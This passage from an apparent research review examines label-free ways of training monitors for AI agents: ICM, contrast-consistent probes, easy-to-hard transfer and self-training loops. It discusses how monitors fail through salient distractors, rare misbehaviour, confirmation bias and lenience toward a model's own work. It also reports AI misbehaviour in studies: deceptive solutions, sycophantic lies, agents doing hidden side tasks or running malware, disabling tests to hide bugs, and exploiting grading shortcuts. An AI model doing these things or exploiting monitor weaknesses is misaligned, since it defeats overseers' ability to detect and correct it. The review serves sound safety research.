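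With a consistency rule added, this method closed 83% to 100% of the performance gap between a model with no examples and one prompted with gold labels. With fine-tuning, the range was 91% to 99%. Even examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap in prompting, perhaps because they showed the model what kind of answer to give. On Alpaca, prompting with one randomly labeled example came within a percentage point of prompting with gold labels. Matching the performance of gold labels on Alpaca is therefore weak evidence that a method has found good labels.

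Increasing the training sets from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples raised accuracy with gold labels by roughly 10 points, while the simple label-free methods gained less, and mostly nothing. Some collapsed to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a large set of gold labels teaches the model something new, while a small one only brings out what it has already learned. They didn't test ICM at this size. Their bootstrapping put equal numbers of "True" and "False" guesses in each prompt, which suits balanced data. Canavan and colleagues found that it does worse with salient distractors or unbalanced training sets.

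Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM with the published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, before the search had labeled all 256 examples. On the gender task, accuracy reached about 65% and then drifted down to about 60%. The original ICM researchers confirmed that the settings matched theirs, and other groups told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems. Stopping at the peak would have given a good result, but a developer without gold labels can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

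Outside researchers have also had success with ICM. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied it to 2,024 everyday moral judgments and got at least 81% accuracy with each of four open models. ICM did worst on questions about which outcome was more pleasant, where two of the smaller models reached only 60%. The failed rerun therefore shows that ICM's results are hard to predict, not that it never works.

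The amount of computation is another obstacle. Each time the search considers a label, it has to recompute the probability of every label already in the set. Even if the search visits each example only once, labeling 256 examples takes about 33,000 runs of the model, and labeling ten times as many takes about a hundred times as many runs, or 3.3 million. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 examples on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

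The original comparisons have two further problems. Wen and colleagues describe the TruthfulQA rule as not allowing two different answers to both be true. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule was based on the gold labels, and two answers to a question had to share a label if their gold labels matched and differ if they didn't. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers in the dataset to a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. The rule forces all four to have the same label, so a model that correctly labels London as wrong also gets the other three right, even if it couldn't have judged them on its own.

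Wen and colleagues worried that their results were too good, so they repeated the experiment using a file with the labels removed. That check wouldn't have caught this leak if the groups of linked answers stayed in the file. Nobody has measured how much of the 90.9% on TruthfulQA comes from the leak, so that figure should count for less than the one for GSM8K, where the rule uses only the numerical answers.

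The original prompts also ended with an extra space, which made the models more likely to continue with a number. Removing the space improved the baselines. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% with no examples, compared with about 65% in the original work, so prompting without examples was enough to get most of the models' advantage over the human annotators.

### Coherence as regularization

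Why should coherent labels be accurate? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical answer. They define the coherence of a labeling as

$$\chi = \sum_{n} \log_2 P\bigl(y_n \mid x_n,\, (x_1,y_1), \ldots, (x_{n-1},y_{n-1})\bigr).$$

Here the model predicts each label from only the labels before it, while ICM uses all the others. The sum is the log probability that the model gives to the whole set of labels, and $L = -\chi$ is roughly the number of bits needed to encode the set using the model's predictions. Ten labels that the model can't predict take ten bits. If the first takes one bit and the model then gives each later label a probability of 0.9, all ten take about 2.4 bits.

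Coherence then works as regularization, which means penalizing complicated solutions so that training doesn't fit accidents in the data. Suppose a developer has $N$ randomly chosen gold labels. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every possible labeling satisfies

$$\bigl|\text{accuracy on all examples} - \text{accuracy on the } N\bigr| \le \sqrt{\frac{2L + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

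For a labeling of 100 bits and $\delta = 0.05$, overall accuracy is within 32 percentage points of accuracy on the gold labels if there are 1,000 of them, and within 10 points if there are 10,000. A shorter labeling has fewer ways to match the gold labels by luck.

A further theorem concerns which model to use for measuring the bits. The best choice is the one whose predictions are closest to the process that generated the true labels, and Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the closest available. This result has several assumptions and limits:

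- The gold labels are a random sample of the questions that matter.
- The probability of a set of labels doesn't depend on their order. This is only approximately true of language models.
- $\delta$ is extremely small, so the theorem is about very unlucky cases.
- "Best" means having the highest guaranteed minimum accuracy. Another method could still do better in ordinary cases, as Qiu and colleagues point out, and they ran no direct comparison.

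The theorems also assume gold labels, but ICM uses none, and with $N = 0$ the bound is infinite. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that pretraining takes the place of gold labels, because the model has already learned from a huge amount of text, but their argument for this is informal.

In one experiment, a small model had to recognize deceptive solutions to hard math problems, which GPT-5 had been told to make wrong but convincing. The small model rated the deceptive solutions as more probable than the honest ones when it judged each solution alone. But when it scored how well solutions to about five related problems predicted one another, the honest ones scored higher. Of these results, this one comes closest to detecting misbehavior. However, each group was entirely honest or entirely deceptive, whereas a rare bad output in deployment traffic would be grouped mostly with honest ones.

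In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to twelve science questions and four emotional ones, seeing the other answers each time. The science answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, and one described photosynthesis as an invitation to explore "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues say they chose this setup because it showed the effect clearly. The answers became more alike, but this didn't improve the explanation of photosynthesis.

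### When the most coherent labeling is a common error

Suppose most people believe something false, and a set of related claims depends on it. A model trained on their writing can predict labels consistent with the error more easily than the true labels, so the erroneous labels take fewer bits to encode.

Another of the theorems shows what happens to the guarantee. If the true labeling takes $L^*$ bits, and the developer picks the labeling with the best balance of accuracy on the gold labels and short length, its accuracy is at least

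$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{4L^* + 2\log_2 e + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

With 10,000 gold labels and $\delta = 0.05$, this minimum is 80% if the truth takes 100 bits. At 1,000 bits it drops to 37%, which is useless for a yes-or-no question. At 3,000 bits it is below zero. So if the most coherent labeling follows a common human error, the theory may guarantee nothing. Qiu and colleagues accept this and say the search may then settle on coherent but false labels.

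They argue that such cases are limited, because the true labeling only has to be more coherent than an average labeling drawn from the model. That condition seems too weak for ICM. A search without gold labels returns the most coherent labeling it can find, so the true labeling would have to be more coherent than every alternative, including the common error.

The theorems treat the gold labels as true by definition, so the labels help only if the people who provide them don't share the error. If the labelers make a mistake that also appears in the text the model learned from, the theorems guarantee that the method will reproduce it.

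Mahbub and colleagues show that one set of questions can have several coherent labelings. They told a model to label survey answers as a Democrat, a Republican or an independent would, and its labels predicted each group's other opinions about as well as real survey data did (81.9% against 81.0%). The group named in the prompt determined which labeling ICM found. If the prompt asks only what is true, the labels could reflect the model's best judgment or the opinions of a typical writer, and a high coherence score isn't enough to tell which.

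TruthfulQA, whose questions are about popular misconceptions, provides some evidence that ICM can avoid common errors. Aside from the leak, this evidence is limited because many writers have already corrected these misconceptions, so a model can learn the corrections as a coherent set too. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect such methods to work where a prominent human belief is wrong.

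Training on human feedback has a similar problem. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback based only on a model's behavior can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. An honest model and one that predicts what people would judge to be true can behave identically wherever people judge correctly.

For a monitor, the common error might be excessive leniency. If programmers usually treat disabling a failing test as routine, a pretrained model will probably predict the label "fine" whenever an agent does it. ICM would then label all these cases "fine", including those where the agent disabled the test to hide a bug.

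## Stress tests with salient distractors and rare misbehavior

Most of the good results for ICM and contrast-consistent search came from datasets in which true and false claims were about equally common, few other features of the text were as salient as truth, and every question had an answer. Deployment traffic lacks all three properties. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lack one of them and tested a range of label-free methods on these datasets. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, which means training on easy examples that people can label in the hope that what the model learns carries over to examples they can't.

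### The methods under test

Each method could use a pretrained model, unlabeled examples of a hard task, and labeled examples of a much easier one. It could not use information about which distractors were present or how many examples were false. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, both weak by current standards, and they had to judge each example without reasoning first.

The three baselines took almost no effort to set up. They were asking the model directly, prompting it with randomly labeled examples, and using a probe with random weights. The label-free methods were bootstrapped prompting (where the model's earlier guesses serve as examples in its prompt), contrast-consistent search, and principal component analysis of contrast pairs. The easy-to-hard probe learned from labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. A prompt and a probe that used gold labels for the hard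 task served as ceilings.

The label-free probes' scores are somewhat optimistic because their setup used information that a developer would not have. Canavan and colleagues read the activations at the layer where contrast-consistent search worked best on ordinary math problems, and they used the correct answers to choose each probe's orientation.

### Distractors that beat the truth

The first test used GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The model saw one correct and one incorrect solution and had to judge whether the first was better. In the sycophancy version, the user added that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. In other versions, one solution had extra exclamation points and question marks, or was in the past or future tense.

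For most methods, the professor's opinion lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while punctuation changed it by less than 5 points and tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than the other two features. That is plausible, but they infer salience from the drop in accuracy, so the explanation can't yet predict which features will lower accuracy. Measuring how much each feature shifts the activations, before training any probe, would make the explanation testable.

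Some of the lost accuracy may come from reasonable trust in the professor. A model that can't solve the problem should consider the professor's answer more likely to be right, and nothing in the prompt warns it that the opinion is random. The same trust would still be a problem in a monitor, since an agent's transcript is full of statements that a step was authorized or that the tests passed, and the agent wrote many of them.

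Two other datasets contain naturally occurring distractors. LIAR consists of political statements labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about leaning, every method produced labels that matched leaning better than accuracy, as intended. When the prompt was about accuracy, the labels still matched leaning better for every method except ensembles built from principal components. An 8B model probably lacks the information needed to classify many of these statements by accuracy. That would explain why the labels matched accuracy poorly, but not why they followed political leaning.

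The result was similar on Civil Comments, a dataset of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. A developer who asks whether an agent exceeded its permissions could get a monitor that instead detects whether the agent's commands look dangerous.

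Normalizing within clusters had been effective at removing the random words "Banana" and "Shed", but it made no appreciable difference when Canavan and colleagues tried it against the professor.

### When almost every command is safe

The next test is the closest so far to monitoring an AI agent. Each example is a sequence of ten bash commands (instructions to a computer's operating system) issued by an agent based on GPT-4o mini. In the safe sequences, the agent was doing a system administrator's task. In the malicious ones, it also downloaded a dummy malware file and ran it with the tenth command. The dataset has 3,438 sequences from 157 tasks, and no task appears in both the training and the test set. The monitor had to judge whether each sequence was suspicious.

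Canavan and colleagues used training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. When 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. That probe trains only on number comparisons, so the mix of bash commands can't affect it. It reached 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B model. Contrast-consistent search had reached 0.75 with the 8B model on balanced data.

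Even an AUROC of 0.87 is modest for rare misbehavior. Suppose the scores of safe and malicious sequences follow bell curves of equal width, and the developer sets the threshold so that 1% of safe sequences raise a false alarm. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.87 then catches about 23% of the malicious sequences, and one with 0.75 catches about 9%. In the earlier batch of 10,000 outputs with 50 bad ones, the first monitor would correctly flag about 12 and the second about 4, and each would also raise roughly 100 false alarms. A training set that is 1% malicious is also generous, because the misbehavior that Anthropic caught was a hundred times rarer.

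The dataset has a flaw that could have made the task too easy. The original experiment sometimes replaced a suspicious command with one from a weaker model, and 58% of the safe sequences contain at least one such command, while none of the malicious sequences do. A monitor could therefore identify some safe sequences by recognizing the weaker model's commands. The reason label-free methods did poorly even on balanced data is less clear. In the blog version of the work, Canavan and colleagues attribute this to distractors such as answer length, but the paper reports that safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths.

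### Probes trained only on wrong answers

When Canavan and colleagues trained probes only on incorrect math solutions, contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis did at least as well as when trained on balanced data. Both did significantly worse when trained only on correct solutions. The first result contradicts the simple account of why imbalance is harmful, which is that normalization should remove the information about truth if every claim in the training set is false.

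A possible explanation is that normalization removes only the average judgment, while the model's confidence varies from one solution to the next. Let $t_i$, between −1 and +1, be how strongly the model represents solution $i$ as correct, and let $v$ be the direction that encodes this. Suppose the "True" text lies at $t_i v$ and the "False" text at $-t_i v$. After normalization, the difference within the pair is

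$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = 2(t_i - \bar t)\,v,$$

where $\bar t$ is the average of $t_i$ over the training set. This is zero for every pair only if the model is equally sure about all of them. If half of the wrong solutions are blatantly wrong ($t = -0.9$) and half are convincing ($t = -0.1$), the variance of $t$ is 0.16. If the correct solutions all have values of 0.8 or 1.0, in equal numbers, the variance is only 0.01. The wrong solutions would then reveal the direction much more clearly, even though they all have the same label.

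If this is right, a probe can still work when its training set is skewed, but only if the model's judgment varies more across the examples than anything else does. Ordinary traffic is a poor source of such examples because the model would judge nearly all of it safe with similar confidence, while topics, tools and lengths vary widely. Borderline outputs might work better than random ones, but this is untested.

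### How far do easy labels reach?

It is surprising that a probe trained on comparisons of numbers can detect malware at all. The hope for easy-to-hard generalization goes back to Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, who measured how much of the benefit of hard training data easy data can provide:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

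Hase and colleagues compared models' scores on hard test questions after training on easy data, after training on hard data, and with no training. If a model gets 60% with no training, 68% after easy data and 70% after hard data, easy data recovers 80% of the improvement that hard data gives. On four question-answering datasets, easy data usually recovered 70% to 100% of it. The researchers think easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, whatever the difficulty of the question.

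*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. The study estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models, divided six datasets into ten difficulty levels, and trained on one level at a time. Training helped most at neighboring levels. As the gap between training and test levels grew, accuracy declined and eventually fell below that of the untrained model.

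The two papers mostly measure different kinds of difficulty. Hase and colleagues ranked questions largely by human standards such as school grade, and Kordi and colleagues found that such rankings have little to do with how hard the questions are for models. When people can't label the examples, human difficulty is the relevant kind, which favors the optimistic result. But the pessimistic result applies when the model itself has trouble recognizing the misbehavior. The drop from 0.87 to 0.67 between the two Llama models would fit this, since the smaller one is probably worse at recognizing malicious commands.

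Misbehavior can also differ in kind from the easy examples. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five types of truth, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds. The probes worked well on one another's test sets but almost entirely failed, with AUROCs of about 0.55, when a model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the types of data together did well on all of them, so a suitable direction exists. But finding it took labeled examples of that kind of lie, and a developer can't supply labeled examples of misbehavior that nobody has seen.

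The cause of the apparent separation between lying and sycophancy is disputed. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) attributes much of it to differences in prompt format and to overfit probes. In its experiments with the same templates for both tasks, the two directions were aligned, though not identical. A deployed probe would still have to handle varied formats.

Ying and colleagues also found that probes trained on simple truths were worse at detecting sycophantic lies in models that had been trained as assistants. The probes' AUROC was 0.74 in the pretrained versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Canavan and colleagues' 0.87 came from pretrained models, so it may be too optimistic for the models that developers need to monitor, which have had further training.

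A cleaner demonstration of what easy labels leave open comes from Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. A model learned through rewards to tell an ally a secret bit (0 or 1) and to tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn either. When Jayabahu tested such a probe on conversations with rivals, its AUROC for the true bit was 0.006, almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. (It also had twice as many examples, and the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may simply have read a copy.)

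Easy examples have the same ambiguity. For "61 is larger than 54", the truth, what people believe and the model's answer to a user are all the same. The labels therefore can't determine which of these a probe learns, and high accuracy on more easy examples doesn't show which one it learned. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes scored perfectly on new conversations with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

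### Questions without an answer

In some transcripts, it's unclear whether the agent misbehaved, as with the computing jobs deleted at Anthropic. A good monitor would give such cases a middling score so that a person could review them. To test for this, Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with opinions on political questions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Correct solutions should get high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and opinions scores in between.

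They measured this with relative confidence, the share of the total variance in scores that comes from variation among the math solutions. If $G$ is the set of math scores and $P$ the set of political scores, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, and each set makes up half of the mixture, then

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\frac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\frac12\operatorname{Var}(G) + \frac12\operatorname{Var}(P) + \frac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}.$$

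Suppose correct solutions score +1 and incorrect ones −1, in equal numbers. The measure then works out as follows.

| Scores of the political opinions | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half +0.5, half −0.5 | 80% |
| Half +1, half −1 | 50% |
| All +2 | 33% |

In the third row, the method is as confident on opinions as on arithmetic. In the last row, it doesn't distinguish between opinions but separates politics from math, which is more a distractor problem than overconfidence. Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, though some had AUROCs above 0.8 on the math. If the two averages are equal, a value below 60% means the spread of the political scores is more than 82% of the spread of the math scores.

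Both failures occurred. Contrast-consistent search separated math from politics. Bootstrapped prompting judged the math well but was just as confident about politics. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report in their LessWrong post that it ended up classifying all the liberal opinions as correct. Each round of guesses presumably reinforced a slight initial lean toward those opinions.

The probe trained on gold labels, with 0.5 as the target for every opinion, gave much better scores. But it could have met that target just by recognizing political content, so the scores are weaker evidence than they seem that the activations encode uncertainty. The researchers concede that mixing two such different subjects is unrealistic. A harder and more useful test would mix clear and unclear cases of the same kind of action.

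### Two attempted repairs

A large collection of probes might include a right direction even when the most salient one is wrong. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, either random ones or principal components. In the version without labels, each probe in turn labels the training set and joins the ensemble. If it agrees with the existing members on half of the examples or fewer, the method reverses its scores so that the probes don't cancel each other out. This reinforces whatever most of the probes detect, which may not be the truth.

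Ensembles of principal components avoided the political distractor on LIAR. It may have helped that the components are perpendicular, so they can't all point along the same distracting direction. But the same approach failed on Civil Comments.

The other repair adds labels from an easy task, the number comparisons. One version trains a probe on the contrast-consistent loss for the hard task plus an ordinary supervised loss for the easy one. Another weights each ensemble member in proportion to $e^{(\text{AUROC}-0.5)/0.1}$, using its AUROC on the easy task. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 thus gets about 55 times the weight of a probe at chance, but if the other 255 probes in an ensemble of 256 were all at chance, it would have only 18% of the total weight.

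These combinations sometimes did better than the methods they combined, but not reliably. The bash results are especially discouraging. The combined methods had the same easy labels as the easy-to-hard probe, plus unlabeled commands, but none scored above 0.75 when nearly all the commands were safe. With the 70B model, the unlabeled data made the monitor worse.

Canavan and colleagues also tried rescaling the probes to keep those along high-variance directions from dominating the ensemble, but this lowered accuracy against the professor. Rescaling may deserve another try, applied to the activations themselves so that all directions start with equal variance. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) supports this approach.

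Another approach creates the missing variation on purpose. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) records a model's activations while the model plays harmless and harmful characters. The main direction of variation among the characters separated the two groups, and it classified deception or sycophancy on several new datasets without further labels. Researchers can request as many harmful characters as harmless ones, which avoids the problem of rarity, but misbehavior that a model acts out on request may differ from misbehavior that arises by itself.

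### Methods the tests left out

The stress tests cover only prompting and probes, not fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. They also include no models that might deliberately interfere with a probe. No later method seems to have been tested on the same datasets, but in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for weak-to-strong methods of training a model to choose the better of two chat responses. One method the agents found trains a contrast-consistent probe, orients it to agree with most of the weak labels, and gives more weight to examples where the probe and the weak labels agree. It recovered 93% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on gold labels. The best earlier method had recovered 23% after a week of tuning by people.

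The task was balanced, however, and the agents could check their scores against the gold labels as often as they liked. On a separate coding task, the agents found they could group solutions by the model that wrote them and learn which groups were usually correct, the same kind of shortcut that the bash dataset permits. When the researchers tried another of the agents' best ideas on production data, it gained half a point, which was within the noise.

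Canavan and colleagues suggest a simple remedy for imbalance, which they did not test. A rough classifier could guess the labels, and the developer could then draw equal numbers of examples from each predicted class. The researchers warn that distractors could mislead this classifier too. Rare misbehavior is also a problem. Suppose 1% of 10,000 command sequences are malicious and the classifier has an AUROC of 0.75. With the threshold from the earlier example, it would flag about 9 malicious sequences and 99 safe ones, so roughly 92% of the supposedly malicious half of the new training set would be safe.

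## A monitor that labels its own training data

Canavan and colleagues suggest balancing a training set with a rough classifier, which means one model's guesses determine what another model learns. In self-training, a model learns from its own guesses, called pseudo-labels, often over several rounds. A developer could keep improving a monitor this way for as long as traffic arrives, provided the guesses contain information the monitor hasn't already learned.

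### Why training on guesses can work

Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, applied the idea to neural networks that read handwritten digits. The network starts with a few labeled images. It labels each unlabeled image with the digit it rates most probable and trains on that label as if it were correct. The unlabeled images have no weight early in training, when the guesses are poor, and gradually gain weight later. With 100 labeled images, adding pseudo-labels reduced the error rate from 21.9% to 16.2%.

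According to Lee, a network can learn from its own answers because examples of one class lie close together, with few examples between classes. Suppose the few labeled images put the boundary between 4s and 9s through the middle of a dense group of 4s. The network has low confidence on every image near that boundary, and training on its best guesses pushes its confidence up. It can be confident about the most images if the boundary moves to a gap that contains few of them, and such a gap is probably where 4s end and 9s begin.

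A wrong guess also becomes a training target, so the network grows more confident in the mistake and repeats it in the next round. Researchers call this confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) studied it on small photographs in ten categories. With 4,000 labeled images, plain pseudo-labeling left an error rate of 11.4%. Training on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion, made the network less sure of its guesses and lowered the error to 7.2%. With only 500 labeled images, the error was still 32.1% even with blending. Arazo and colleagues then put a minimum number of labeled images in every batch, so that correct labels kept counteracting the wrong guesses.

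*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) likewise reports that confirmation bias gets worse with fewer labels and depends on the accuracy of the early pseudo-labels. A monitor with no gold labels is the extreme case, but a pretrained language model makes far better first guesses than an image network that has seen only a few hundred labels.

### When correct labels outvote wrong ones

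Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved that self-training corrects errors instead of reinforcing them under certain conditions. Two examples are neighbors if small changes that shouldn't affect the label could make them nearly identical. The theorem requires the pseudo-labels to be wrong on less than a third of each class, and any small group of examples to have a neighborhood more than three times as large as the group. Wrongly labeled examples then have many correctly labeled neighbors. If training also pushes the classifier to treat neighbors alike, the classifier can't fit both the wrong labels and the correct ones around them, and it fits more labels by following the correct ones.

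The result is a limit on the error of the trained classifier:

$$\text{error after} \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{error before} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

Here $\mu$ is the share of examples so close to the other class that a small change could move them across the boundary. The number $c$ is either the ratio of neighborhood size to group size or one divided by the highest pseudo-label error rate in any class, whichever is smaller. Suppose the pseudo-labels are wrong on 10% of each class, neighborhoods are at least ten times as large as the groups, and $\mu$ is 0.1%. Then $c = 10$, and the error falls from 10% to at most 2.4%.

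A monitor could violate these conditions. For example, if the labeler misjudges every transcript in Portuguese, and those transcripts resemble no others, they have no correctly labeled neighbors to outweigh the error. Authorized and unauthorized deletions may also look almost the same, which makes $\mu$ large.

Rare misbehavior is a problem even when the conditions hold. In the earlier batch of 10,000 outputs with 50 bad ones, a labeler that catches 80% of the bad outputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others makes about 110 mistakes, an error of 1.1%. With large enough neighborhoods, $c$ is 5, so the theorem limits the error after self-training to at most 0.55%, even if $\mu$ is zero. But a monitor that flags nothing has an error of 0.5%. Self-training could therefore turn a useful labeler into a monitor that misses all the misbehavior without violating the guarantee.

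### Five rounds of labeling and training

Image networks guess and learn in the same way, with one quick pass over the input. Language models can also reason at length before answering, which gives them a slower and usually better judgment to learn from. Martin and Roger built a label-free loop around this difference, using models from the Qwen3 family that can answer with or without reasoning:

1. The model reasons about each unlabeled transcript and then gives a verdict.
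2. The model trains to output the same verdict as a single token, with no reasoning.
3. The trained model labels the dataset again with reasoning, and the cycle repeats.

The model improved with each of five rounds and approached the performance of one trained on gold labels, whether it answered in one token, reasoned once, or combined several reasoned verdicts. Martin and Roger show the results in a graph, but their text doesn't give the loop's AUROC values or name its dataset. The experiment they describe just before the loop trained Qwen3-8B on ControlArena, a set of about 4,000 transcripts in which an AI agent either does a coding task faithfully or also carries out a side task that the user didn't request. These side tasks are much closer to misbehavior than trivia or arithmetic is, although researchers had assigned them.

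The rise in AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94 comes from a different experiment, in which Qwen3-8B trained on *labeled* conversations about cyberattacks. The model trained only on one-token verdicts, but both scores measure its performance with reasoning. Training it to judge immediately therefore also improved its judgments after reasoning. The loop can keep improving the monitor only if this happens. Otherwise, the second round of reasoning would produce much the same labels as the first, and progress would stop once the immediate verdicts were as accurate as the reasoned ones.

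### Where the new information comes from

To judge a transcript in one token, a model has to compare, in a single pass, everything the user asked for with everything the agent did. If it can reason first, it can list the requests and the actions, then look for an action that no request explains. This lets it find evidence already in the transcript, and training on the resulting verdict teaches it to spot such evidence quickly.

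Training also seems to make the reasoning more reliable. Before labeled training, the model detected a given side task in only some of eight attempts. Afterwards, it detected the task in nearly all of them and was more likely to give a high suspicion score when it did. If the loop works similarly, it helps partly by making the model more consistent at detecting what it already detects occasionally.

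This account also implies that a model can learn little from its reasoned verdicts if they are no better than its quick answers. If the quick judgment improves but the reasoning doesn't, later rounds add little. Martin and Roger found that one-token training on labeled data had only small and inconsistent effects on the reasoned verdicts of GPT-OSS-20B, which normally reasons before every answer, so the loop may work less well on that model. Like ICM, the loop can't discover an unstated company rule. Each round will also reinforce any excuse that the model's reasoning regularly accepts.

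Matching gold labels on one dataset is also a limited achievement, because even training on gold labels may not prepare a monitor for new kinds of misbehavior. Anthropic prompted open-weight models to lie in 12 settings, then used labeled examples to train the same models to report whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lies but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Larger models that were only prompted often did better than the trained detectors.

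Five rounds may also be too few for confirmation bias to appear. *Learning from Self-Generated Responses* (2026) trained a model's reasoning on the model's own judged attempts, and accuracy eventually fell while its certainty kept rising.

### Flagging too much and ignoring the prompt

In their experiments with labels, Martin and Roger found that training on a single task can damage a monitor in two ways, which they call "overflowing" and "sticking". They saw overflowing when a model trained to detect whether a conversation involved a cyberattack began to flag conversations about chemical weapons and misinformation, although the prompt still asked only about cyberattacks. They saw sticking when they showed the model similar conversations but asked whether the user was French. It kept answering yes to the harmful ones, though it had answered this question correctly before training.

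The two failures probably have a common cause. If every training example comes with the same question, a model can label them all correctly without using the question. If cyberattacks are the only kind of harm in the data, the labels fit "Is this harmful?" as well as "Is this a cyberattack?"

Further training on general instruction data, which consists of ordinary requests and answers, largely corrected both failures and made the model only slightly worse at its original task. The order of training matters because a verdict contributes one token to the training loss, while an answer in the instruction data contributes about 4,000 on average, so the verdicts have too little influence when the two are shuffled together. In a related experiment with 3,000 verdicts and 200,000 instruction examples, Martin and Roger trained on all the verdicts first, and the resulting monitors did about as well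 as those trained on verdicts alone. Multiplying the weight of each verdict by 125 also helped.

They did not test for either failure in the label-free loop, where the consequences could be worse. Suppose a developer wants to catch unauthorized actions, but after one round the model also flags authorized commands that look dangerous. If the model's reasoning has the same fault, it will label those commands "bad" in the next round, and the broader definition becomes the training target. A developer who changes the policy between rounds could also get labels that follow the old policy.

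But the loop might also correct itself. Martin and Roger measured both failures in one-token answers, whereas the loop's labels come from reasoning, which lets the model reread the question. A developer could easily check this by changing the question after each round and seeing whether the reasoned verdicts change with it.

### Do models go easy on their own work?

Developers often monitor a model with a copy of it or a closely related model, as Anthropic did when it had Claude Opus 4.6 review internal traffic. If such a monitor judges related models leniently, its pseudo-labels will have the same bias.

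The most relevant evidence comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models as monitors of code and of computer-use agents. In one experiment, a model wrote a patch for a software bug and then rated whether the patch was correct. When the model reviewed the patch in a new conversation, its ratings separated working patches from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in a later turn of the conversation where it wrote the patch, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. In another setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a dangerous patch when the conversation implied that the model had written it.

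Letting the models reason more did not reliably reduce the bias. The bias was also not a general preference for familiar code. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. By contrast, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that on a task with no correct answers, the labels "self" and "other" alone raised and lowered scores. The judges' preference for their own selections disappeared when they didn't know who had made each one.

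Showing the monitor each transcript in a new conversation, with no mention of its author, is an easy way to avoid most of this bias. Martin and Roger's prompts already present transcripts as material to classify. But the bias is easy to overlook. When a model rated another model's patches in the biased formats, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, so a test on a fixed set of other models' outputs would not have exposed it.

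A smaller preference may remain even in a new conversation. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had models from four families compare pairs of answers, with no model judging its own. To avoid mistaking quality for favoritism, the study compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Each family got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others. Judges also found text from their own family about twice as predictable per token. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, though this doesn't prove that familiarity causes it.

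Some of the earlier evidence for self-preference was misleading. A judge that votes for its own wrong answer may be favoring itself or may just be unable to solve the problem. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, this correction accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant. The remaining self-preference may matter more for capable models. On one dataset of open-ended requests, three small Qwen2.5 models showed no self-preference after the correction, but the 7B, 14B and 32B models still favored their own worse answers by 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points.

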